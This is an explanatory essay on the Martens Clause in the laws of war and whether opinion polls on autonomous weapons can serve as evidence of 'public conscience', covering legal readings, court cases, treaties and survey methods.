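# Measuring public conscience on autonomous weapons through opinion research

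## What is the Martens Clause, and why has it led people to poll the public on autonomous weapons?

The Martens Clause is a provision of the laws of war for situations that no treaty covers. Its modern wording is in Article 1(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions of 1949. In such situations, the clause keeps civilians and combatants "under the protection and authority of the principles of international law", which derive from "established custom", "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

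Established custom means the unwritten rules that states follow and accept as binding. The principles of humanity require humane treatment and respect for human life and dignity, according to a 2018 report by Human Rights Watch, a research and campaigning organisation, and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. Lawyers also use the phrase more technically, for the idea that the means of waging war have limits. The dictates of public conscience are harder to define, and their meaning remains in dispute. The same report describes them as moral guidelines based on a knowledge of right and wrong, but the Protocol's definitions, in Article 2, do not include the phrase.

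### From a quarrel over occupation to a clause about weapons

The clause is named after Fyodor Fyodorovich Martens, a Russian diplomat and jurist who proposed it at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. The delegates were stuck on how much authority an occupying army should have over the local population. The great powers wanted a treaty that set out the rights and duties of occupiers. Smaller states objected because the draft rules came from an earlier political declaration that, in their view, protected civilians too weakly. They disagreed in particular about civilians who took up arms against the occupier. The great powers considered them unlawful fighters whom an army could execute on capture, while the smaller states considered them lawful combatants. Martens's wording left this question unsettled, which allowed the negotiations to continue. Resistance fighters whom the treaty did not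 cover could still claim whatever protection the general principles of international law gave them.

The 1899 version of the clause, in the preamble to the second Hague Convention, was to apply only "until a more complete code of the laws of war is issued" (quoted in Ticehurst, *The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict*, 1997). The 1977 version has no such limit, which makes the clause a standing rule. *The Modern Relevance of the Martens Clause* raises the possibility that the Geneva Conventions supplied the fuller code, which would leave the clause with little purpose. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes and interprets the laws of war, takes the opposite view in its commentary on the 1977 Protocol. It argues that no code can ever be complete and that the clause keeps its principles applicable to any new situation or technology.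 On this view, a rule first written about occupied populations is also relevant to new weapons.

Later treaties often repeat the clause, though not always where it has much legal effect. It recurs in the preamble to the fourth Hague Convention of 1907. Each of the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 includes a version in its article on withdrawal, to make clear that a state leaving the treaty is still bound by other law. Human Rights Watch also traces the clause through the preambles of weapons treaties, from the 1925 protocol on poison gas to the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. A preamble creates no binding rule, though lawyers use it to interpret the rules that follow. Additional Protocol I puts the clause in the body of the treaty, among its general principles, which is why debates about new weapons usually start from that version.

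### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Pollsters and campaigners also call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons", "fully autonomous weapons" or "killer robots". *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a 2023 article on American attitudes to them, describes an existing example, the Israeli Harpy. The Harpy is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target and then destroys itself in hitting it. It looks for radar signals and dives when it finds one that fits its programmed parameters. Once it dives, the people who launched it can no longer call it off.

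A remotely piloted drone may fly, land or refuel without help, but a person still chooses the target and decides to fire. Even a drone with a good deal of automation is therefore not an autonomous weapon if a person decides to attack.

The label covers a wide range of weapons, and a poll respondent may have any of them in mind, or one from a film. The Harpy attacks radars, but the phrase "killer robot" suggests something that hunts people. In its 2018 report, Human Rights Watch defined fully autonomous weapons as those that act without "meaningful human control" and wrote that they did not yet exist, although the Harpy already met the plainer definition above. In November 2026, activists said that drones able to strike on their own had been used in a few conflict zones but were not widely deployed, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026),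 an Associated Press story.

### The gap in the law

As of December 2026, no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed them since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular kinds of arms and includes the Martens Clause in its preamble. The CCW's Seventh Review Conference closed on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and opposition from the United States, Russia and others blocked the mandate, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The parties instead asked a group of experts to work out the text of an instrument in 2027 and 2028, but did not decide whether it will be binding. The ICRC (2026) regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules.

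It is not obvious that this is a gap in the clause's sense. Russia argued at the conference that existing law already governs these weapons, and it is right in one respect, since every weapon falls under the general duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. Human Rights Watch replies that these duties apply only in general terms, and that no rule addresses a machine that decides for itself when to use force. The answer depends largely on what "not covered" means. If a general rule is enough to cover a case, hardly any weapon is ever uncovered and the clause has almost no use. If it takes a specific rule, autonomous weapons are among the clearest examples of an uncovered case. The second reading seems better, since the first would defeat the purpose the ICRC's commentary gives for the clause, and a US military tribunal at Nuremberg also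 spoke of cases that "specific provisions" leave out.

With no treaty rule to apply, a lawyer would turn first to customary international law. A customary rule requires both state practice and *opinio juris*, a state's belief that the law requires it to act that way. If states refrain from building a weapon because it costs too much, no rule results, however long they refrain, but a rule may be forming if they refrain because they believe the law forbids it.

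Neither element currently gives opponents of autonomous weapons much support. Some states use such systems or are developing them, and the states most invested in the technology resist new limits. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that support or are open to negotiating a binding instrument. But a state's call for a new rule is weak evidence that it believes existing law already contains that rule, and may even suggest that it believes the opposite.

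A survey of citizens would not help to prove customary international law, because custom grows from the conduct and beliefs of states. Polls can matter to the legal question only if public conscience adds something that custom does not, and lawyers disagree about whether it does.

### How pollsters came into it

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, partly on the basis of the Martens Clause. The report conceded that there was no consensus among experts and laypeople, but said that a large number of them found the idea of such weapons "shocking and unacceptable", and that states should consider their view when determining what public conscience dictates.

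Charli Carpenter, a political scientist who studies how humanitarian norms arise, noticed that the evidence for this was anecdotal. Most of the dispute over autonomous weapons was about hypotheticals, such as whether they would break the laws of war, make wars more frequent, or spare soldiers' lives. But how people feel about handing targeting decisions to a machine could be measured right away. So in 2013 Carpenter placed questions on a survey by the polling company YouGov, and reported the results in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter?* Of the 1,000 Americans surveyed, 55% opposed the weapons. Other pollsters followed, some of them explicitly with the clause in mind.

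A poll of 1,000 people can show what a whole country thinks only if they form a representative sample, meaning that they resemble the country's population. The classic way to get one is to draw names at random. For Carpenter's poll, YouGov instead chose people from a standing panel of volunteers so that the sample matched the population on gender, age, race, income, region, education and several political traits. Matching works well for the traits on the list, but it cannot correct for a difference that nobody thought to include, such as a greater interest in technology among people who join online panels.

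The margin of error is how far chance in who was sampled could have shifted a result. For a random sample of *n* people in which a share *p* gives some answer, the usual margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and 95 samples in 100 will fall within that distance of the true figure. With 1,000 people and 55% opposed, the margin is about three percentage points either way, so opposition in the population is probably between 52% and 58%. For a matched panel, the formula is only an approximation. The margin accounts only for chance in who was sampled, so a poll that asks a misleading question can have a small margin of error and still give a misleading result.

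A baseline question asks whether people support or oppose autonomous weapons, without offering arguments or a scenario. Most polls on these weapons consist of such questions. The answers are easy to compare across years and countries but hard to interpret, because a person who dislikes war in general will oppose an autonomous weapon and might have opposed a bomber too. *Algorithmic Aversion?* makes this criticism of the early surveys.

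A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the wording of a question or the information supplied with it. Critics of the campaign suspected that talk of "killer robots" was producing one by frightening people who would otherwise have had no strong opinion. Researchers can test this with a survey experiment, in which they randomly assign people to different versions of a question. The groups should then be alike in everything else, so any difference in their answers beyond what chance would produce can be attributed to the version they saw.

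Carpenter built a simple wording experiment into the 2013 poll. Half the sample read about autonomous "weapons" in dry military language, and the other half read about "lethal robots". The two halves answered almost alike, with differences inside the margin of error. This is useful evidence against a large wording effect but weaker evidence against a small one, because with 500 people in each half, a gap of less than roughly six points could plausibly be due to chance.

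Later experiments vary more than a name. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, 999 US citizens each read one of five versions of a story in which a commander on a UN-mandated operation must choose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one. The versions differed in how likely each drone was to hit the wrong target and in whether the story named someone responsible for civilian deaths. This design can show which considerations affect people's opinions, while a baseline question measures only their initial opinions.

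### The argument from polls to law

The case for treating poll results as evidence about the law comes down to four steps:

1. The Martens Clause has legal force, so that it counts against a weapon in law if the weapon offends the dictates of public conscience.
2. Public conscience is what the public thinks.
3. Polls measure what the public thinks.
4. Polls show that the public rejects autonomous weapons.

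Campaigners seldom state the argument this bluntly. Human Rights Watch holds that the opinions of the public and of governments together reveal the dictates of conscience. It cites the surveys but ranks experts' open letters and statements above them because, it argues, experts have thought about the matter for longer. This weakens the argument's second step, because if careful thought is what counts, a majority of quick survey answers is at best a stand-in for it.

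Carpenter was cautious about the third step, noting that diplomats who wrote of public conscience probably meant the whole world's, while the survey covered one country. Yet the openDemocracy article also argues that international law requires American policymakers to take American public opinion into account. That is true only if the first two steps hold, and a survey cannot establish either.

The steps also depend on one another. If the relevant public is all of humanity, even a well-run national poll measures the wrong thing, and the philosopher Rob Sparrow, writing on the ICRC's blog in 2017, doubted that anyone had a reliable way to find out what most of the world's people think about any topic. If the relevant public is each state's own, polls are much easier to run, but a weapon could violate the public conscience in one country but not in the next, which is an odd result for a clause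 about principles of international law.

*Algorithmic Aversion?* summarises the clause as prohibiting means of warfare that are contrary to public conscience, and reports the campaigners' view that using autonomous weapons in the face of public opposition would violate it. The wording of Article 1(2) is milder. It doesn't mention weapons or prohibitions, but places people under the protection of principles derived partly from public conscience. Deriving a ban from that wording requires an argument about what the clause does.

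The four steps may also lead to two conclusions. One is that autonomous weapons are already unlawful, whatever states later agree. The other is that states ought to agree on a treaty against them, as Human Rights Watch recommends. The first conclusion requires all four steps to hold, and the first step to hold in a strong form. The second can hold without some of the steps, since a government may reasonably care what its citizens think about a weapon even if no clause obliges it to.

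## Is public conscience a source of law in its own right?

The argument that polls bear on the law begins with the claim that the Martens Clause gives public conscience legal force. Lawyers disagree about this, and most hold one of three views. On the narrow reading, the clause is only a reminder that customary international law still binds states on matters a treaty does not cover. On the moderate reading, judges and officials should use public conscience to interpret existing rules. On the broad reading, public conscience can by itself make a weapon unlawful, even if no treaty or custom forbids it.

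The wording of Article 1(2) leaves open whether custom, humanity and public conscience can each produce law alone, whether they can do so only together, or whether only custom can.

### The narrow reading

The United Kingdom defended the narrow reading of the Martens Clause before the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, when the court was considering whether nuclear weapons are lawful. It accepted that the lack of a treaty ban did not make the weapons lawful. But it argued that the clause did not make them unlawful either, because its terms require a lawyer to point to a customary rule that prohibits them. The wording gives this some support. People "remain" under protection, which suggests that existing law carries on, and they are protected by principles "of international law", not directly by public conscience.

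Powerful states tend to prefer this reading, as Sparrow noted on the ICRC's blog. The United States takes the clause to mean that older custom remains in force after a new treaty and that new custom can still form, according to a footnote in Theodor Meron's *The Martens Clause, Principles of Humanity, and Dictates of Public Conscience* (2000). Russia told the ICJ that the Geneva Conventions and their Protocols had made the clause redundant, but Ticehurst points out that the Conventions and the Protocols both restate the clause.

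Paulina Rob, a legal researcher in Cologne, distinguishes three ways to read the Martens Clause as a reminder about custom in *Study 2.0 Featuring the Martens Clause*, part of a 2025 Articles of War series on customary law. The clause may confirm that custom binds states alongside a treaty, or that a rule can be customary even if the treaty's drafters left it out. It may also warn against assuming that states are free to do whatever the law does not mention. Germany's military manual adopts this third reading and adds that an act is not necessarily permissible just because no treaty or custom expressly forbids it. The United Kingdom argued the opposite before the ICJ, saying that if no prohibitive rule applies to a state, its conduct must be permissible.

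The main objection to the narrow reading is that it makes much of the clause redundant. If public conscience counts only once it has become custom, the drafters could have stopped after the word "custom". Human Rights Watch's *Heed the Call* (2018) relies here on Judge Dionisio Anzilotti's principle, stated in a 1934 case between France and Greece, that a lawyer should look for a reading that gives every word a meaning.

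Defenders of the narrow reading have a partial answer. *The Humanization of International Law* (Meron, 2006), which reworks the earlier article, argues that armies at war are tempted to read the law restrictively, so even an obvious reminder is useful. This explains why states keep the clause, but not why they keep the phrase "public conscience" in it.

The drafting history may support the view that public conscience is not a source of law in its own right. Hayashi (2008), in *The Martens Clause and Military Necessity*, finds that the delegates of 1899 did not intend the clause as a statement of general humanitarian values. They chose its words to end a dispute over occupation, so it may never have had a precise legal function. But the states that wrote Additional Protocol I moved the clause from the preamble of the draft into the body of the treaty, which suggests they thought it had some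 legal effect.

### The moderate reading

Antonio Cassese, an Italian jurist and judge, proposed a middle course in his 2000 article *The Martens Clause: Half a Loaf or Simply Pie in the Sky?* The article concludes, in a passage quoted by Human Rights Watch, that when an international rule is in doubt, lawyers must interpret it to fit "general standards of humanity and the demands of public conscience". Meron holds a similar view. This reading is attractive because it gives every phrase in the clause an effect without letting public conscience make law on its own.

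Cassese applied the idea in the same year, as presiding judge in the *Kupreškić* case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, about a 1993 attack on the Bosnian village of Ahmići. The trial chamber rejected the broad reading because it found that international practice did not support treating humanity and public conscience as independent sources of law. But it held that judges must refer to them, "as a minimum", whenever a humanitarian rule is "not sufficiently rigorous or precise". The rules at issue, which require attackers to take precautions for civilians, leave commanders a good deal of discretion, and the chamber used the Martens clause to read that discretion narrowly.

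The *Kupreškić* judgment contains the clearest judicial statement of what the Martens Clause does, and lawyers still rely on it. ABILA's *Martens Clause* (2025), from a study group of the American Branch of the International Law Association, quotes it in recommending that states add the clause to a planned treaty on crimes against humanity. But it is a trial chamber's view. The presiding judge, Cassese, had already published much the same view as a scholar, so his article and the judgment are closer to one authority than to two.

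The clause's wording also poses a difficulty for the interpretive view, because the clause applies to "cases not covered" by a treaty, and interpretation needs a rule to interpret. The difficulty disappears if "not covered" means that no specific rule deals with the case, since the general rules can still be interpreted. But on this view public conscience can only influence how an unclear rule is interpreted, and cannot forbid a weapon that clearly complies with existing rules.

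### The broad reading

On the broad reading of the Martens Clause, public conscience can be a source of law in its own right. Diego Mauri, in *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describes a kind of case where this matters. An autonomous weapon attacks a combatant, whom the laws of war allow soldiers to kill, and follows every rule on civilians and precautions. The Vatican still objects, because no person decided to kill. Mauri argues that the Martens Clause could give this moral objection legal standing.

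The best textual argument for the broad reading comes from Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen, who dissented from the ICJ's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. Established custom is enough to create a customary rule, so the drafters would have had no reason to require humanity and public conscience as well. The three must therefore be alternatives. The preamble to Additional Protocol II, the 1977 treaty on civil wars, offers some support, since it omits custom and mentions only humanity and public conscience. Hayashi explains that its drafters apparently thought the regulation of civil wars was too recent for much state practice to exist. If so, they expected public conscience to protect people where custom could not. But the preamble also omits the words "international law", so the protection it describes may not be a legal one.

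Meron gives a reason to distrust the argument from Article 1(2). The 1899 clause described principles of international law as resulting from "usages", humanity and public conscience. Usages are habits that are not yet law, so the three could easily be elements that together produce law. The 1977 drafters replaced "usages" with "established custom", which is already law. Meron thinks this confused the resulting law with one of the elements that produce it, and made the clause illogical. Shahabuddeen's argument works on the 1977 wording but much less well on the original, so it rests on a change that may have been careless.

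Critics of the broad reading also raise two practical objections, the first about consent. States normally make international law by signing treaties or through their practice, and Hayashi observes that they would lose this control if public conscience could bind them by itself. Ticehurst objects to this control and argues that the law of war should reflect the views of the world community at large. The United States, for example, told the ICJ that no custom on nuclear weapons could arise over the objections of the states that have them. A rule like that lets the owners of a weapon veto its prohibition.

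The other objection is harder to answer. Christopher Greenwood, a British international lawyer, considers public conscience too vague to support a separate rule of law. Even someone who wants to take the veto away from powerful states needs to know what public conscience dictates. Ticehurst answers that the clause provides an objective way to determine natural law, which is supposed to bind everyone because it is right, not because states agreed to it. But this assumes that people can establish what public conscience dictates more reliably than they can establish natural law, which is the point in dispute.

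### The Nuclear Weapons opinion

The UN General Assembly asked the ICJ whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The court answered in July 1996 with an advisory opinion, which does not bind states but carries great weight. This proceeding has produced more argument about the Martens Clause than any other.

The governments that took part differed widely on what would show the public conscience. Australia cited treaties and declarations on human rights and the environment, many of which did not mention nuclear weapons, as "cumulative evidence" that weapons with such effects no longer fit the dictates of public conscience. Nauru, arguing on a parallel request from the World Health Organization, cited statements by experts on the laws of war who held no government post, including a 1989 declaration by an international association of lawyers that using nuclear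 weapons is a war crime. The United States insisted that the clause could not transform public opinion into customary law.

The court said that the clause's "continuing existence and applicability" were not in doubt and called it an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but did not explain how it works. It concluded that using nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to the laws of war, but that it could not decide about an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. In Meron's reading, the majority judged nuclear weapons by the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants and the ban on causing unnecessary suffering, rather than by the dictates of public conscience. The court neither adopted nor rejected the broad reading, so the opinion does not refute that reading, but it does count against it. Nuclear weapons were about as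 strong a case as any court was likely to get, and the majority decided it without asking what public conscience required.

Shahabuddeen's dissent takes up this question, starting from the majority's finding that the clause is a rule of customary law. A rule must require something of states, and Shahabuddeen could not see what a mere reminder of other rules requires. The dissent also points to 1899, when the Belgian delegate opposed several draft provisions but voted for them after Martens read out the declaration that became the clause. Shahabuddeen inferred that the delegate thought the declaration supplied the missing protection, and that the other delegates agreed, since none objected.

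That inference is plausible but uncertain. Delegates may also accept wording to keep a conference from failing. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that a minority of scholars doubt the usual account, among them Rotem Giladi, who argues that Martens used humanitarian language to advance Russia's interests as an occupying power.

Shahabuddeen held in dissent that the content of public conscience could change with "the outlook and tolerance levels of the international community", but wanted the court to rely only on authoritative sources. This leaves less room for opinion research than the quoted phrase might suggest. Shahabuddeen looked to resolutions of the UN General Assembly, including one from 1983 that condemned nuclear war as contrary to human conscience. States had not adopted these resolutions unanimously, so they probably could not prove a customary rule, but Ticehurst argues that they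 are still evidence of the public conscience.

General Assembly votes make public conscience easy to document, but using them changes what the phrase refers to. Diplomats vote on instructions, so the "public" becomes a majority of governments, and public conscience becomes a looser version of *opinio juris*. Judge Christopher Weeramantry, who also dissented, relied on the growth of human rights since the Universal Declaration of 1948, which is less tied to any one vote. In his view, this growth must affect what public conscience dictates.

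### What courts have accepted as evidence

Courts have used the clause more often than they have explained it. International criminal tribunals frequently turned to the clause's ethical content when they could not find state practice, according to *When state practice does not exist* (2021), an article on their case law. Hayashi classifies the decisions by the role the clause played in each.

Judges have most often read the Martens Clause narrowly, using it to confirm that custom applies. In *Hadžihasanović*, the prosecution accused commanders in the Bosnian war of failing to punish crimes by their subordinates. The commanders argued that no rule on command responsibility existed for civil wars, because Additional Protocol II contains none. The Yugoslavia tribunal replied in 2002 that, given the Martens Clause, silence in a treaty does not amount to permission, and it found the rule in custom.

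The *Kupreškić* chamber also used the Martens Clause to find, on thin evidence, that custom forbids reprisals against civilians, as Additional Protocol I does. A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act that one side commits to make the other stop breaking the law. The chamber admitted that it could not show widespread and constant practice, but held that *opinio juris* could play a much greater role than practice in this area because of the clause. Critics replied that the chamber should have examined practice more thoroughly, and some states openly deny that any such custom exists.

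The ICJ may have gone further still in *Nicaragua*, a 1986 case about American support for rebels in that country, and in its Nuclear Weapons opinion. In both, it identified basic humanitarian principles without examining state practice, referring instead to the Martens Clause or to "elementary considerations of humanity". Some scholars conclude that the court was applying general principles that do not depend on custom, which would come close to the broad reading. Hayashi leaves the question open because the court still described the rules as customary.

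In all these cases, the judges applied a rule or principle that a treaty already contained, and the clause helped them extend it to states or conflicts the treaty did not cover. There is no such rule for autonomous weapons, so a court that banned them on the basis of public conscience would have to create one, which none of these courts did.

None of the judges appears to have relied on an opinion poll either. Meron and Hayashi together discuss about ten decisions that involve the Martens Clause or the idea of humanity behind it, and neither reports a court that consulted a survey or refused one. The judges relied on treaties, resolutions, earlier judgments and the stated views of governments. A poll would therefore be new to the courts, but they have not ruled it out.

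### Earlier weapons

States have often mentioned conscience when banning a weapon. The table shows how it appears in the main treaties, as Human Rights Watch and ABILA quote them.

| Treaty | Reference to conscience | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva Gas Protocol, 1925 | "General opinion of the civilized world" has condemned gas | Reason for the ban |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Use would be "repugnant to the conscience of mankind" | Reason for the ban |
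| CCW, 1980 | Martens Clause in full | Protection in cases the treaty does not cover |
| Protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | None of its own, but it belongs to the CCW | Argument in the negotiations |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Role of public conscience, "as evidenced by the call for a total ban" | Reason for the ban |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | Martens Clause in full, and the role of public conscience | Protection in uncovered cases, and reason for the ban |
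| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Any use would be "abhorrent" to the dictates of public conscience | Moral judgment on use, and reason for the ban |

In all of these treaties the prohibition comes from the articles, and conscience appears in a preamble or in the arguments that led to the treaty. The nuclear treaty comes closest to making conscience a rule, but its preamble first says that any use would be contrary to the laws of war, then adds that use would "also" be abhorrent to public conscience. The drafters seem to have regarded the offence to conscience as additional to illegality. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not mention public conscience at all, and its ban is no weaker as a result.

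Blinding lasers are the closest precedent for autonomous weapons, because states banned them before armies had used them, and under the convention they now use to discuss autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch emphasises that governments, international organisations and campaigners all invoked the Martens Clause in arguing for the ban, which is good evidence that public conscience can help to produce a treaty. But few of them seem to have thought that the clause made the treaty unnecessary, which is some evidence against the broad reading. This evidence is not conclusive, because states sometimes write a treaty to confirm what is already illegal.

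Meron reaches much the same view from the wider record. Abhorrence contributed to the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, but states have seldom prohibited a weapon solely because it offended humanity or public conscience. In his view, except in extreme cases, the clause cannot by itself make a weapon unlawful. As an example of public opinion influencing the law, Meron cites the 1998 conference that created the International Criminal Court. Delegates there made it a war crime to recruit children as soldiers because public feeling was so strong, although existing state practice gave them little basis for it.

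The preambles to the treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons cite a "call", meaning an organised public demand for a ban, as evidence of public conscience. No preamble in the table refers to a survey. A campaign can show that many people care enough to act, which a poll usually cannot, but it does not show what everyone else thinks.

If public conscience is only a motive for making law, and not a rule itself, it has no legal effect on governments it fails to persuade. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons.

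### Article 36 reviews

The Martens Clause may come up in a state's legal review of a new weapon, long before any court considers the weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether the Protocol, or any other international rule that binds that party, would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. The Martens Clause is part of the Protocol, so reviewers have to decide whether and how to apply it.

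Human Rights Watch quotes the ICRC's 2006 guide to these reviews. Under the guide, a weapon that existing rules do not cover would be contrary to the Martens Clause if the reviewing state finds that it contravenes the principles of humanity or the dictates of public conscience "per se" (by its nature). This applies the broad reading of the clause to procurement. The ICRC was more reserved in a 2018 paper on autonomous weapons, which described a continuing debate over whether the clause is a binding legal standard or an ethical guideline and did not take a side.

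On the narrow reading, a reviewer can skip public conscience and move on to custom. On the moderate reading, it matters only where a general rule gives no clear answer for the weapon. If the 2006 guide is right, public conscience is a separate test that a weapon can fail. That test is likely to have little effect in practice, because the state conducts the review itself, usually on a weapon it already wants.

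Opinion polls are also poorly suited to the review. A reviewer examines one weapon with a known design and purpose, such as a loitering munition that attacks radars, while most polls ask about autonomous weapons as a class. Majority opposition to the class would not show that a particular weapon is by its nature contrary to public conscience.

### What a poll could do under each reading

The moderate reading has the best support of the three. It gives meaning to the whole clause, the one tribunal to address the question directly adopted it, and it fits how courts have decided cases. But no authority has settled the question, and how a poll could be used depends a great deal on which reading is right.

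If the narrow reading is correct, a poll is not evidence of what the law is, but it can still affect the law indirectly. Meron points out that popular opinion influences the opinions of governments, and that those make up *opinio juris*. A government that came to believe autonomous weapons were illegal because its voters opposed them would be contributing to a customary rule. The legal evidence would be the government's belief, and the poll would only help to explain why the government holds it.

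On the moderate reading, a poll could help interpret a rule if the rule is unclear and the poll addresses the unclear part. For example, the laws of war forbid an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage, but they do not expressly state that a person must weigh the two for each attack. A judge who was unsure whether they require this could ask which answer better suits the public conscience. A poll on that specific question would be relevant if the judge accepted polls as evidence at all. A baseline question like Carpenter's would help very little, because the answers do not show what respondents want the rules to require. The judge would also have better-established evidence to consider, such as resolutions, treaties and government statements.

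A poll could help ground a prohibition only under the broad reading, which would also test it most strictly. The clause refers to what public conscience "dictates", which suggests a firm demand, and a bare majority that would prefer a weapon not to exist hardly amounts to one. Even Shahabuddeen, the judge most willing to let public conscience decide a case, wanted authoritative sources. A poll of volunteers from a commercial panel would not qualify by itself, but it could serve as supporting evidence by showing that a General Assembly resolution against a weapon reflects what people think as well as how their governments voted.

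## Is public opinion the same thing as public conscience?

Public opinion is the sum of the views that individuals report when asked. The Martens Clause refers instead to public conscience, and people who write about autonomous weapons disagree over how close the two are. Some equate public conscience with what most people think. Others count only moral beliefs, look for agreement among polls, experts and governments, or treat public conscience as the conclusion of an open public debate. A judge who accepted that public conscience carries legal weight would still have to choose a definition before using a poll to measure it. A poll alone proves less under the more demanding definitions.

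### Majority opinion

The case for majority opinion starts with the word "public". If the drafters had wanted the conscience of lawyers or ministers, they could have written that. Carpenter, whose 2013 survey began the polling on autonomous weapons, defended a version of this view in an exchange on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics. Carpenter suggested that the drafters wanted to capture people's "gut sense of right or wrongness" and to use the humane impulses of the masses to check elites, who can be coldly calculating about war.

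Carpenter admitted to not being a historian of the period, and the historical record offers little support for Carpenter's view. Martens proposed the clause to get governments past a deadlock, and modern opinion polling began only in the 1930s, so nobody in 1899 was thinking of a poll result. This does not rule polls out, since lawyers may use new kinds of evidence to apply an old clause.

The philosopher Peter Asaro, quoted by Human Rights Watch, holds that conscience implies "feeling compelled by, or believing in, a specific moral obligation or duty". People can dislike a weapon without feeling such an obligation, and answers to a question that offers only "support" or "oppose" don't show whether they feel one. Carpenter reports on Good Authority, a political science site, that opponents of a ban also argue that public opinion is too divided and too easy to manipulate to serve as a standard.

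If public conscience were the same as majority opinion, 55% opposition to a weapon would show that conscience forbids it, 55% support would show that conscience permits it, and a later poll could reverse the answer. Opinion can change quickly. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling?* reports a South Korean exercise from August 2011 in which citizens met to discuss reunification with the North. Before the discussion, 53% of them agreed that South Korea should possess nuclear weapons. Afterwards, 34% did. If conscience were majority opinion, this group's conscience would have favoured nuclear weapons before the discussion but not after it.

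A defender of majority opinion could ask for a larger majority, or for one that lasts. Those conditions seem sensible, but justifying them requires some view of what a conscience is.

### Moral beliefs only

Conscience limits what people will do to pursue their interests. In a 2016 post on Duck of Minerva, Carpenter responded to a new survey experiment by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, in which Americans supported autonomous weapons more when the question presented them as effective or as protecting US troops. Carpenter argued that the experiment measured how far people will depart from their moral starting point for practical reasons, and so did not measure public conscience at all.

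Carpenter used the example of torture. In some surveys, a number of people became more willing to accept it when given a scenario with an imminent attack and told to assume that torture would work. But Paul Gronke, Darius Rejali and their collaborators found that a majority of Americans opposed torture throughout the Bush administration. Carpenter interpreted this to mean that practical concerns shifted some people's opinions without changing the public conscience.

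Carpenter had asked the 2013 respondents to explain their answers in their own words, then sorted the explanations to find out which beliefs were moral. The vast majority of supporters wanted to protect American military assets, and few mentioned civilians or any other humanitarian aim. Opponents tended to cite moral and ethical principles, along with some fears of a robot dystopia. Carpenter concluded that public opinion might be split but that public conscience clearly favoured caution.

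In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz replied that nothing in the Martens Clause limits conscience to "normative beliefs", meaning beliefs about what is right. Such beliefs are also hard to identify. One person may want to spare civilians because killing them is wrong, and another because killing them would undermine the war's legitimacy. A belief based on costs and benefits can still be moral, unless the clause requires a Kantian ethics that ignores the likely consequences of an act. Horowitz added that moral attitudes are often unconscious, so people may be unable to put them into words for a researcher to classify.

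Horowitz is right that people can reason morally about consequences, as when someone accepts a weapon because it would kill fewer people on every side. His textual argument is weaker, because "conscience" must add something to "public", and moral belief is the obvious candidate. Carpenter's distinction can still hold if it separates concern for everyone affected from concern for one's own side, rather than principles from results.

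If the wish to keep troops alive is not a dictate of conscience, neither is the fear that a faulty robot will turn on the troops who launched it. Carpenter found that some opponents had practical fears, so fewer people oppose the weapons on grounds of conscience than oppose them overall.

### Several kinds of evidence together

Human Rights Watch does not rely on polls alone. The argument of *Heed the Call* (2018) runs as follows:

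1. The dictates of public conscience are shared moral guidelines that shape what states and individuals do.
2. The word "public" calls for the views of many kinds of people and bodies. Two sources matter most, the opinion of the public and the opinions of governments.
3. Polls and the views of experts are both evidence of the public's opinion. Polls are not enough by themselves, because the wording can influence the answers and respondents may not have considered the moral question. Experts have usually thought about it for longer.
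4. Majorities in several polls, experts from many fields and more than 100 governments have objected to fully autonomous weapons.
5. Almost every state that spoke at a CCW meeting in April 2018 stressed the need for human control over the use of force, and a requirement of human control is in effect a ban on weapons that lack it.
6. The public conscience is therefore strongly against these weapons, and states should ban them by treaty.

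The second premise comes from Meron, who thought that a range of opinions would guard against immoral views among governments and the people. That is a good reason to combine sources, and another is that they have different weaknesses. Polls reach ordinary people, but without giving them time to prepare. Open letters come from people who know the subject, but only from those who chose to sign. If these sources agree, chance or a badly worded question is an unlikely explanation.

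This works only if the sources are reasonably independent of one another, and in 2018 they were not entirely independent. Human Rights Watch cites the 75 organisations in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which it co-founded and coordinated. It also cites a letter from more than 20 Nobel Peace laureates and a statement signed by more than 270 experts. The Nobel Women's Initiative, which sat on the campaign's steering committee, helped to organise the letter. The statement came from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a co-founder of the campaign. The signatories presumably meant what they signed, but part of the agreement among experts reflects the reach of one campaign.

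The experts also objected for different reasons. More than 160 religious leaders called the weapons an affront to human dignity, which is a moral objection. An open letter signed by over 3,500 scientists and others warned mainly of an arms race, and the AI company DeepMind told a British parliamentary committee that it was particularly worried about global stability. Human Rights Watch distrusts polls partly because the answers may not reflect moral consideration, and the same doubt applies to some of its expert evidence.

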